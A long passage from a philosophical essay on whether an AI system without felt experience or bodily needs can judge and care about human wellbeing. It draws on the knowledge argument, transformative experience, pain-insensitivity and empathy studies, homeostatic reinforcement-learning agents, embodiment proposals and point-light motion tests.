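Silence is a barrier for human outsiders too, though people sometimes break it, as Weizenbaum did by writing about his own. But describing an experience may not be enough to convey it. Collins thinks it implausible that someone could learn to imagine giving birth or being tortured only by talking to people who have gone through it, even if the learner could answer every question a judge might ask.

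## Whether judging someone's good requires having felt what they feel

If Collins is right about what talk can convey, a midwife who has never had a child may be unable to imagine what labour feels like, but she can still tell when a labour is going badly and what will ease it. Many people still believe that an adviser who has never felt anything cannot judge what is good for people who have feelings. Their argument has four steps.

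1. Part of a person's good is how her experiences feel to her.
2. One can know how an experience feels only by having had that experience or one like it.
3. An AI system has had no such experiences.
4. Therefore it cannot know that part of a person's good.

Few philosophers deny that feelings are part of a person's good, and hedonists think they are all of it. It is unsettled whether any AI system has experiences, but even a conscious one is very unlikely to have had labour pains or sore feet. Whether this stops it from judging a person's good depends on whether experience is the only way to learn how something feels, and on whether a judge who doesn't know how something feels can know how good or bad it is.

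### Bats, Mary and a Martian

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that we cannot know what some experiences are like because we are too different from the creatures that have them. Most bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat. We imagine things using our own experience, and Nagel thought that nobody could work out what bat sonar is like by adding to human experience or taking parts of it away. He thought the same problem arises between people, and did not expect to grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. People who are similar enough can know what each other's experiences are like, but this becomes harder the more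 they differ.

A language model is in some ways less like a nurse than a bat is, since bats get tired and hungry. But Nagel allowed that people can form a "schematic conception" of a bat's inner life, which includes some versions of pain, fear and hunger. A vet who has only this conception can see that a torn wing hurts, treat it, and keep the bat warm and away from cats. Prospect's *What it's like to be a bat* argues that the conception is becoming more detailed, as biologists have found that many species see well and that bats combine sight with sonar. Nagel argued that nobody could complete this conception, but an incomplete one may be enough to look after a creature.

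The philosopher Frank Jackson invented Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, and restated her case in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986). She knows all the science of colour vision, but when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all information is physical, a view he later gave up. The argument about advisers depends only on the weaker claim that Mary's study had left her ignorant of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions a real counterpart to Mary, Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision but could not see colour himself.

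The same article describes an older case that is closer to a language model's situation. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no feelings of compassion or piety who studies people at a ceremony marking the armistice. Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict every response, including everything people said. It would still lack the kind of empathy that depends on having had such feelings.

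Suppose a widow asks this Martian whether she should go to the ceremony. It knows that the two minutes' silence will make her cry, that she will want her brother beside her, and that she will be glad afterwards that she went. Although the Martian has never felt what she feels, it is hard to say what a human friend could add to its advice.

### What the missing knowledge consists of

Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. Daniel Dennett thinks she gains nothing. If she really knew all the science, he argues, she would recognise at once that a blue banana was the wrong colour. Most others accept that something changes for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in Jackson's reasoning, including that what she gains is information.

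David Lewis rejected that assumption in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). He argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Mary before her release is like someone who has read everything about swimming but cannot swim. If Lewis is right, an adviser who has never been tired lacks a skill but need not be missing any fact about the nurse. The skill is useful because people often estimate how bad something would be by imagining it, but there may be other ways to make the estimate. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Mary must already know what red is like before she can imagine or recognise it. This objection leaves open whether she has also learned a fact.

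A more popular reply among philosophers who think everything is physical is that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. If John has forgotten his own name, he may know that John is in Amsterdam without realising that he himself is there. When he works this out, he gains knowledge, though he hadn't missed any fact about anyone's location. On this reply too, an adviser could know every fact about the nurse's exhaustion without knowing them in the way she does.

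Having had an experience is also not enough to know that somebody else is having it. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who moves from a colourless room to one with abstract paintings and furniture in arbitrary colours. Marianna now knows what it is like to see blue, but she cannot tell which of four slides (red, blue, green and yellow) matches the way a clear sky looks to other people. Similarly, a colleague who has known both exhaustion and despair may still mistake one for the other in the nurse.

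The claim that only experience teaches how something feels is also too simple. Lewis made an exception in a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, where he wrote that you will never know what Vegemite tastes like unless you taste it, or something else produces the same experience, or counterfeit traces of it, in you. Yuri Cath goes further in *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) and argues that this kind of knowledge comes in grades.

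Cath's main example is war. A veteran has *gold* knowledge, which draws on the experience itself. An ambulance officer who has never been to war can have *silver* knowledge if she reads veterans' accounts and imagines what they describe by drawing on her memories of treating terrible injuries and how that felt. Someone with no similar experiences who reads the same accounts can have *bronze* knowledge. She knows true answers to the question of what war is like but cannot imagine it. Bronze knowledge can be more or less complete. A reader who has learned that soldiers sometimes feel elation in combat knows more than one who has learned only about the fear.

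A system that has never felt anything could have bronze knowledge at most. Most people who advise the bereaved, the addicted or the dying have silver rather than gold, and a young doctor may have bronze. Cath also thinks that some very simple experiences, such as seeing red, may be out of reach for anyone who has not had them, because they have no parts that other experiences could share. Night shifts, by contrast, are made up of sore feet, boredom, worry about mistakes and missed breakfasts with the children, and the nurse could describe each of these.

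### Choosing a life one has never lived

L. A. Paul extended Mary's case to large decisions. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers a woman who is deciding whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like for her. Decision theory tells her to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is

Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome),

the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. In this case V depends on how motherhood would feel. Paul argues that the woman cannot know this in advance, any more than Mary can know whether she will find red joyful or frightening. Having a child may also replace her central preferences with different ones. Paul calls experiences that change people in both ways *transformative*, and she concludes that choosing by imagining them is not rational, whichever way one chooses.

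Several philosophers reply that such experiences are less alien than Paul thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their suggestions. Meena Krishnamurthy points to similar experiences, and babysitting is an obvious one. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parenthood brings a lack of money and sleep, which graduate students already know. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can imagine parenthood by scaling up from an evening of minding a child. Paul answers that someone who has had similar enough experiences has already been through the transformation.

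Another reply matters more for AI systems because it doesn't depend on imagination. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can still choose rationally by relying on what others say about its value. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) likewise argues that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of parents say having a child made their lives better by 10 points and 30% say it made them worse by 5. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points.

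The calculation goes wrong if the woman differs from the average parent. Suppose that only 20% of parents with her history of depression report the gain, and 80% report the loss. Her expected value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a person who can't rule out belonging to such a group does not know that the general odds apply to her. This is a serious problem, but a woman who consults her own mother faces it too, and an adviser who has read thousands of accounts is better able to notice that the group exists.

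Paul's argument therefore gives little support to the view that people should take such questions to other people rather than machines. If nobody can judge a transformative experience without having had it, the woman herself cannot judge it, and neither can a childless friend. A friend with children knows only what their own experience of parenthood was like. The argument weakens the case for relying on one's own imagination, so other people's reports become the main evidence for everyone.

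### What pain is like, and how bad it is

"Knowing about someone's pain" can mean knowing what it is like, how bad it is, what causes it or what relieves it. A pharmacologist who has never had a migraine may know its causes and remedies better than any sufferer. People can also learn how bad a pain is without sharing it, even though badness seems to be part of the feeling. They can ask for a rating from 0 to 10, ask whether it is worse than a broken wrist, or watch what the sufferer gives up to avoid it. Someone who knows that a patient with cluster headaches would rather have surgery than another month of attacks knows a good deal about how bad the attacks are.

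These methods don't settle whether two people who rate their pain a 7 are in equally bad pain. But a doctor who has had cluster headaches faces the same problem, since she knows only what her own 7 felt like.

An adviser who accepts hedonism has to know how bad a pain is, but may not need to know what it feels like if there is another way to learn how bad it is.

Some desire theories count only fully informed desires, and full information may include what the alternatives are like. If so, the orphan monk would have to know what it is like to work as a gardener in the town. To help him, an adviser needs to know what he would want if he had that knowledge, but doesn't need to have it too. Former monks who took such jobs are good evidence of what he would want. Under an objective list theory, an adviser needs to know what pain does to friendship, work and learning, and people with chronic pain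 have written a lot about this.

### Simulation and theory

Whether an adviser can judge someone's good without having felt what they feel depends partly on how people work out what others feel. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of this. On the *simulation* account, a person imagines being in someone else's situation, lets her own mind react, and attributes that reaction to the other person. On the *theory* account, she applies generalisations about how situations, beliefs, desires and feelings are connected, which she has learned much as people learn how plants or engines behave.

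In a 1982 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two men, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a taxi to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. 96% of people said Mr Tees would be more upset. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took this as evidence for simulation, because he thought people were more likely to have imagined being each man than to have a theory about missed flights. A defender of the theory account can reply that "a near miss is more annoying" is not hard to learn. A language model could learn it from stories about missed trains.

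The two accounts make different predictions about a system unlike us. If simulation is the only method, a system that never feels fatigue or fear has no such reaction to attribute to anyone, so it should judge feelings badly, and bodily feelings worst of all. If people use a theory, a system that has learned the same theory should judge well where it has good evidence and badly where people seldom report what they feel. The accounts also predict different mistakes. Someone who simulates will tend to attribute her own reactions to people who don't share them. For example, a manager who likes working at night may assume that the nurse does too.

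Many researchers now think that people use both methods. By studying people who have never felt pain, researchers can find out how much a person loses when simulation is unavailable.

### People who have never felt pain

Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition. One woman gave birth without discomfort, and a three-year-old boy broke a bone in his foot and kept walking on it. A boy in Pakistan entertained people by sticking knives into his arms, and died after jumping off a roof.

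The French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested 12 people with this condition in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the 12 showed any discomfort when researchers applied prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. They and a larger comparison group then rated how painful described events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, would be to other people. They also judged pain from facial expressions, and rated it in video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, without seeing the victim's face or hearing a cry.

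The patients' responses to the described events matched the comparison group's, and their responses to the faces were very similar. They gave the clips lower and more varied ratings and reacted to them with less distress. Patients with higher scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while the comparison group showed no such link.

These results fit neither account perfectly. If people could judge pain only by simulating it, the patients should have failed all three tasks. They had evidently learned from other people which events hurt and what a face in pain looks like. But people who had felt pain had an advantage when neither words nor a face indicated how much an accident hurt. An AI assistant reading a message is usually in a position like the patients' when they answered the questionnaire, because the user describes what happened in familiar terms. When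 someone mentions an unusual accident without saying how it felt, the assistant's position may be closer to the patients' when they watched the clips, but the assistant can ask how it felt.

In a second study, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched injuries and pained faces. According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers predicted that if people understand another's pain by automatically re-creating it, the patients would show less activity in two areas associated with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Christian Jarrett's *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009) reports that both areas were active in both groups. Danziger and colleagues concluded that this activity may reflect how upsetting the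 sight is rather than a copy of the pain. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective, as one would expect if they were working out what others could simulate.

Jarrett mentions that the patients had presumably been lonely or bereaved, and may have drawn on that kind of pain to understand physical pain. In Cath's terms, their knowledge may have been silver. This possibility limits what we can conclude about AI from the study. Every group of people has suffered in some way, so no study of people can show how well a judge with only bronze knowledge would do. The groups were also small, and a study of 12 patients could easily miss a modest difference.

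Having felt pain does not guarantee that someone can judge it well in others. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* describes a study that compared nurses' pain ratings with those of their patients, who had coronary artery disease. The nurses' ratings were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% of the time and too high 12.4%. The article also cites a review of 13 studies, which found that health professionals were more likely than patients' relatives to underestimate pain. Nurses and relatives have presumably all been in pain, so the relatives' advantage must come from something else, perhaps knowing the patient.

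### Asking someone who has been there

People usually decide whether they would enjoy something by imagining it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared this with relying on a stranger's reaction. In one experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Each had either information about the man or a report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. In another experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. In both, students who knew only how someone else had reacted made more accurate predictions than those who knew about the event. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent.

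The women who relied on imagination had human feelings, had met plenty of men, and were predicting their own reactions. These are all the advantages an adviser needs, according to the argument from experience. Yet they predicted less accurately than women who had another woman's verdict. An AI system could pass on such a verdict without ever having enjoyed anything.

In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that it is better to know how much someone else enjoyed an experience than to know anything about the experience itself. The experiments don't support so strong a claim, because they involved short, mild events and the other person was a fellow student, who probably had similar tastes. One nurse's opinion of ten years of night shifts would be a much weaker guide for another nurse, though the opinions of a thousand nurses, sorted by age and family situation,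 might be a good one. The nurse might still ignore them, since both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event would be more useful than another person's reaction to it. According to Time, people still preferred their own predictions after they had seen how wrong these were.

Disability is a more serious case in which imagination misleads. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency doctors, nurses and technicians, who treat severe spinal cord injuries, to imagine having one. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people who had such injuries were glad to be. The comparison leaves out patients who had died, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

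When disabled people say their lives are good, they may mean good for someone in their circumstances. Riis and colleagues (2005) reduced this problem by asking people about their mood at the time. For a week, handheld computers prompted 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people at random moments to record how they felt. The two groups' moods were about the same on average, but healthy people expected the patients to be much less happy. The usual explanation is that people who imagine an illness think about what they would lose, forget how much of an ordinary day would stay the same, and underestimate how far they would adapt.

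A healthy person who imagines being paralysed feels horror, and mistakenly assumes that people who have lived with paralysis for years feel it too. An adviser without reactions of its own could avoid this mistake by relying on what paralysed people say. A language model may still make it, because it has also learned from the much larger number of healthy people who write about how terrible paralysis must be. Whether it does depends on whose accounts its training leads it to favour.

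### The limits of testimony

Testimony can therefore replace much felt experience, but only if people can and do put that experience into words and judge their own lives correctly.

Some experiences are hard to describe. Nagel thought that people lack the vocabulary to describe even their own experience adequately, and if simple sensations have no parts, there is little to say about them. Words are sometimes missing for social reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on transformative experience cites Elizabeth Barnes's point that "brave inspiration" is a readily available way for disabled people to think of themselves, while "thriving person in an unconventional body" is not. A model that has learned the usual phrases will tend to repeat them. Good descriptions can also fail because nobody believes them. In Nomy Arpaly's example, a depressed person's family are confident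 that they can imagine how he feels and do not accept what he tells them.

Other experiences go unrecorded because the people who have them write little. Babies, people with advanced dementia and people with severe intellectual disabilities leave almost no testimony, and hundreds of millions of adults cannot read or write. Others write about them, but a carer's account of a man with dementia is partly an account of what it is like to care for him. People who live with him can see him flinch or settle, which gives them an advantage over any reader. That advantage comes from being with him, since they, like an AI system, have no memory of having advanced dementia themselves.

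People can also be wrong about their own condition. In 2003 the sleep researcher Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their performance on tests of attention and memory kept getting worse, until it was as poor as after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then changed little. A nurse who says she has got used to night shifts may be reporting truthfully how she feels and still be unsafe to drive home.

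Someone's good is hardest to judge when they are content with very little. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such contentment to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call desires that shrink to fit what is available *adaptive preferences*. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows in that society were generally worse off. Sen thought the widows had learned not to expect good health or to complain of its absence.

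It is hard to doubt the widows but believe the people with spinal injuries without applying a double standard, because outsiders could dismiss what either group says as the result of adaptation. Paul illustrates the problem with vampires in *Transformative Experience* (2019). If every vampire recommends becoming one, being a vampire may be wonderful, or the bite may have distorted their judgement. Barnes argues elsewhere that discounting disabled people's contentment as adaptation assumes that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute.

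Evidence other than what people say about their contentment can sometimes separate the cases. A doctor can examine the widows and find illnesses they did not report. One can also ask whether people know of alternatives, and whether those who later gain one are glad of it. This evidence will not settle everything, because theories of wellbeing differ on what it is evidence of. A hedonist must say that an ill widow who really feels content is to that extent doing well, while on an objective list theory that includes health, she is doing badly whatever she feels.

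None of these checks requires the adviser to have felt what the widow feels. A neighbour who had lived the same life and felt the same way would probably also have told the survey that she was in good health.

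## Whether a system without needs can understand and care about ours

A neighbour who misjudges a widow's health may still care enough to bring her soup, while an adviser could know exactly what would be good for her and not care whether she gets it. Many people suspect that AI systems are like the adviser. One proposed reason is that they have no body that can go hungry or fall ill.

1. To care about someone, a being must have things matter to it.
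2. Things matter only to a being with needs, which has to keep its own condition within certain limits or cease to exist.
3. An AI system has no such needs.
4. Therefore it cannot care about anyone.

Some defenders of the argument add that such a system cannot fully understand people either, because so much of what people do is an attempt to meet their needs.

### Bodies that keep themselves going

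A human body has to keep its core temperature close to 37 degrees Celsius, and the sugar, salt and water in its blood within similarly tight ranges. This process is called *homeostasis*. A person who is short of water produces less urine and gets thirsty, and one who overheats sweats and looks for shade. *Interoception* is the sensing of these conditions through nerves and chemical signals from the organs to the brain.

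The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings are how an animal experiences the regulation of its own body. Hunger, pain and exhaustion are signs that something is wrong, and comfort is a sign that all is well. A thermostat also keeps a room near a set temperature, but a cold room does it no harm. An animal that stops regulating itself dies, so on Damasio's view its feelings are good or bad from the start. *Shared worlds, shared minds* similarly describes interoception as the way organisms learn what matters to them, and contrasts this with how current AI systems learn.

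In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building machines on this model. They suggested making robots vulnerable, rather than tough as engineers usually do, by using soft, sensor-filled materials that can tear or overheat. Such a robot would have to look after itself and would have something at stake in what it did. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others extended the idea to empathy in 2023. They warned that a machine that only recognises and imitates emotions would behave like a sociopath, and argued that empathy can restrain an AI system from doing harm only if the system is itself vulnerable.

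### Agents that share food

Man later tested part of these proposals in simulation. Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and its fuller version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), start from an experiment with capuchin monkeys. When a mesh separates two of these monkeys and only one has food, the one with food will often let the other have some.

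Each of the two simulated agents has an energy level, either High or Low. At every step a High level has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. A run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row. Only one agent, the Possessor, can reach the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. At each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own level to High, or passes the food to the Partner, which sets the Partner's level to High.

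The Possessor learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. Its reward depends on a *drive*, D, which measures how far its internal state is from the desired one:

reward = β(D now − D at the next step),

where β is a constant that sets the scale. D is about 0.05 when the agent is High and about 3.00 when it is Low. With β set to 1 for simplicity, a recovery from Low to High therefore earns about 2.94, and a drop costs the same amount.

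Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. In two of them they coupled its drive to the Partner's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Drive coupled to the Partner's | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shares often, whatever the Partner's state |
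| Full | Yes | Yes | Shares mainly when the Partner is Low |

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Without coupling, passing the food earns the Possessor nothing and carries a one in ten chance of dropping to Low, an average loss of 0.29, so it does better by eating, whether or not it can observe that the Partner is starving. With coupling, the Partner's recovery earns the Possessor half of 2.94, or 1.47, which outweighs the risk.

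The same pattern appeared in two more demanding settings. In one, the Possessor had to carry food from one end of a corridor to the other. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until its partner brought it food.

In the 2025 version, the Possessor could no longer read the Partner's energy level directly. It received only an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from the Partner's internal state. The Possessor could learn to infer energy from expressions by comparing its own, then apply what it had learned to the Partner. In the corridor, coupled agents that had learned this kept both parties alive for between 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that could read the expressions but had no coupling.

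This is a small-scale example of simulation. It worked because both agents expressed their energy by the same formula, much as members of one species do. A robot whose internal states are battery charge and motor temperature would not share such a formula with a nurse.

All four versions of the Possessor had needs, yet two of them let the Partner starve. The other two passed food because the researchers had added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own. If they had removed the Possessor's own drive and kept the Partner's, the Possessor would still have gained by passing food. The experiment is good evidence that knowing about another's need does not by itself produce help, but it doesn't show that a helper must have needs of its own.

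Developers already do something similar to coupling when they reward a language model for replies that people prefer. But this ties the model's reward to people's approval, and people sometimes approve of what is bad for them.

### Internal embodiment for language models

Kadambi and colleagues, who include Damasio and someone who works at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for giving current models something like needs. The journal *Neuron* published their paper on 1 April 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*).

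Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who asks "Where is the salt?" The person sitting next to the salt understands this as a request, knows where their own hand is and how to grip the shaker, and passes it. Kadambi and colleagues think people draw on bodily experience at each of these stages, while a model only processes the words. But a language model can also explain that the guest wants someone to pass the salt, so the example is less telling than it seems. The model lacks a hand, which is part of external embodiment. Internal embodiment would matter if the model also had to know what it is to want something.

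They propose giving models internal variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal. These would persist and change as the model worked, and would affect which actions brought it reward. Current models mostly pass information forward from input to output, so the design would also need feedback loops that let a model monitor and correct its own state. Training data could combine recordings of movement with simulated signals from inside a body. The variables need not copy human biology. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* gives uncertainty, processing load and confidence as examples of variables that don't.

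Kadambi and colleagues also want new tests, since existing ones measure only how well a model deals with the outside world. One would check whether a model keeps its internal variables stable by "resting" or looking for "food". Another would let several agents affect one another's internal states and check whether the agents share resources when one is in distress. A third would test self-monitoring, which is hard to establish from what a model writes, because a model can criticise its previous answer by reading it as it would read anyone else's, without using any information about its internal state.

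The authors expect all this to make AI safer. UCLA Health quotes one of them, Marco Iacoboni, as saying that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors", resist manipulation or behave consistently. Kadambi describes the human body as a built-in safety system that registers when a person is uncertain or depleted. The authors argue that a model with some equivalent would be more likely to hold back or ask for more information when unsure, and less likely to be harmfully indifferent to people.

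The evidence for these claims is thin. The researchers who make them acknowledge that nobody had yet given a multimodal model internal embodiment in the biological sense, and some of their evidence linking internal states to helpfulness comes from simulations like Yoshida and Man's. The human safety system also fails in the situation where the nurse would need it, as it did for Van Dongen's sleep-deprived volunteers. Developers can penalise confident mistakes in training without giving a model any needs, so supporters of internal embodiment would have to show that their method works better.

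### A person made of dots

Kadambi and colleagues also describe a task that is easy for people but hard for models. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed that people can recognise a walking person from a few moving points of light at the joints, known as a point-light display. When Kadambi and colleagues gave models a single still frame of such a figure with its limbs extended, Gemini 2.0 identified it as a constellation. Later versions identified a body, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees.

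In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 158 displays of one person, in actions such as sweeping a floor or climbing a ladder, and 70 displays of two people, in interactions such as shaking hands or quarrelling. Models had to choose the right description of each display from three options. Two human testers got about 93% right. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 37.6% on the single figures and 35.1% on the pairs. Guessing would give 33.3%.

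The models received eight consecutive frames from each clip as small still pictures. At an ordinary rate of 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, in which someone sweeping a floor hardly moves the broom. The researchers list the small number of frames among the likely causes of failure, along with the lack of a built-in model of the skeleton and of any experience of moving. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that models also struggle to draw such figures, with over 90% of the 53 tested unable to produce even a basic human figure out of dots.

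If people need bodily experience to see the figure, then people who have never made a movement should have trouble recognising it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested this with eight people born without arms or with only partly formed ones. They watched gradually longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, and needed no more of each clip than other people did to recognise the action. In point-light displays, however, the seven participants who had legs typically named 10 of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group. They did as well as the comparison group on leg actions, and they named nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video.

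So having the relevant limb helps when the picture is poor, as Kadambi and colleagues would expect. But these participants still recognised about half of the arm actions from dots alone, and they had no trouble with ordinary video, which is what an assistant with a camera would receive.

Networks with no body can also learn to recognize actions from moving dots. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, trained a network on ordinary videos of ten actions, then tested it on the same kinds of action shown as six moving dots, a format it had never seen. It got 69% right, compared with 10% for guessing, and an improved version did about as well as people. Standard video networks did far worse. The successful network used the movement of small patches of the picture instead of their appearance, so it could not learn to identify an action by the look of a lawn or a football.

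*Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) reports a similar result with fields of dots in which no single frame shows a person. After seeing only ordinary videos of five exercises, such as push-ups and lunges, 22 people recognised 84% of the exercises in one type of dot video and 79% in another. A network with separate pathways for form and movement also did well above chance, though not as well as people. Its success with the dots depended on the movement pathway.

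Animals may not need much bodily experience either. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* describes studies in which two-day-old babies preferred a walking chicken made of dots to a rigid moving object, but showed no preference between a coherent walker and a scrambled one. UCLA Health's claim that even newborns can recognise the dots as human is therefore too strong. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) report that chicks hatched in darkness approached dots moving like an animal the first time they saw any, even when the animal was a cat. A chick has never walked like a cat, so their preference must come from something other than practice, presumably evolution.

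The language models in the dots test are now several generations old, and it is unclear how the newest ones would do. Related tests suggest that movement remains a weakness. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) found that multimodal models still struggle to reason about moving scenes, partly because their training data seldom require close attention to movement. Adding explicit information about the three-dimensional layout raised accuracy on one task from 63% to 80%. In *SOMA* (2026), further training on video greatly improved two open models' understanding of body movement. Adding recordings of the body's motion made only a small difference, and made one of the models slightly worse on one kind of question.

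These results suggest that models fail the dots test mainly because of their training and design. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and architectures to solve the problem. The test also provides little evidence about internal embodiment, since a network can learn to recognise a limping walker without having anything like pain.

### Recognising a feeling and caring about it

Recognising that someone is in pain is part of *cognitive empathy*, the accurate judgement of what another person feels or thinks. *Empathic concern* is being moved to help because another person is suffering. A torturer needs cognitive empathy to tell how much pain the victim is in, but empathic concern would make it harder to continue.

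Language models do well on tests of cognitive empathy. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or what it would be best to do. In one, a colleague has stolen a man's idea and is being praised for it, and the test-taker chooses among responses such as arguing with the colleague, talking to a superior and saying nothing. The models chose the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. ChatGPT also wrote new questions, which were about as difficult for people as the originals.

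In such tests, a model chooses from a few possible answers to a direct question about feelings. This doesn't show that it would think of the feelings unprompted, which is where the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested fell short. The results are still evidence against the idea that identifying an emotion requires re-creating it. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* adds to that evidence. It reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise other people's expressions efficiently, though their own faces have never been able to copy them.

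Concern is harder to test for, so researchers have often asked whether a reply sounds concerned. In a 2025 study by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, people rated an AI's replies to descriptions of personal experiences as more compassionate than those of selected human writers, including trained crisis-line workers. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues, people who had described their troubles felt more heard when they received AI-written replies than when they received human ones, but labeling the replies as AI-written reduced the effect. Matan Rubin and colleagues found in 2025 that people rated the same AI-written reply as more empathic when they believed a person had written it.

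Ovsyannikova's readers still rated the AI's replies more highly when they knew who had written them, so the research doesn't support the summary, sometimes given, that readers prefer the AI's replies only until they learn the source. But readers usually respond less favourably to the same words when they know an AI wrote them. One likely reason is that people want more from sympathy than suitable words. They also want a sign that someone chose to spend time on them, which a kind message from a busy friend gives and a message that took a machine two seconds does not.

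These ratings can't show whether a writer cares. Con artists also write warm messages, and some of them have psychopathy, a condition that involves a lack of remorse and concern for others. People with psychopathy get hungry, tired and hurt like anyone else, and many can tell what other people feel. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting one another. Brain areas that are active when people themselves feel touch, pain or emotion responded less in the offenders than in other people. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared.

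Having needs is therefore not enough to produce concern for others, even when combined with the ability to share their feelings. Supporters of the argument from needs can reply that many people with psychopathy feel unusually little fear, which may be why other people's fear does not move them. That may explain some cases, but it does not show that a machine with needs would be kind. People who cannot feel pain can still be concerned about someone else's, but like everyone, they have other needs, so no human case can show whether concern is possible without any.

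If the nurse's adviser did not care about her, she would depend on its engineers to have anticipated what a caring friend would do. Such a friend asks again the next day, notices when she says too quickly that she is fine, and tells her things she does not want to hear. Concern makes people do this even when nobody is checking or paying them. Engineers could build a system that followed up and spoke frankly, and the nurse would benefit from it whether or not it cared.

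### Patterns of emotion inside Claude

How a model behaves does not reveal what produces the behaviour, so researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a study published in 2026, they had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories and identified a pattern characteristic of each emotion.

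The patterns also appeared outside fiction. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller and asked for advice, the pattern for fear grew stronger and the pattern for calm grew weaker as the researchers raised the stated dose towards a dangerous level. Only the number in the message changed, so the model was responding to what that number meant for the user.

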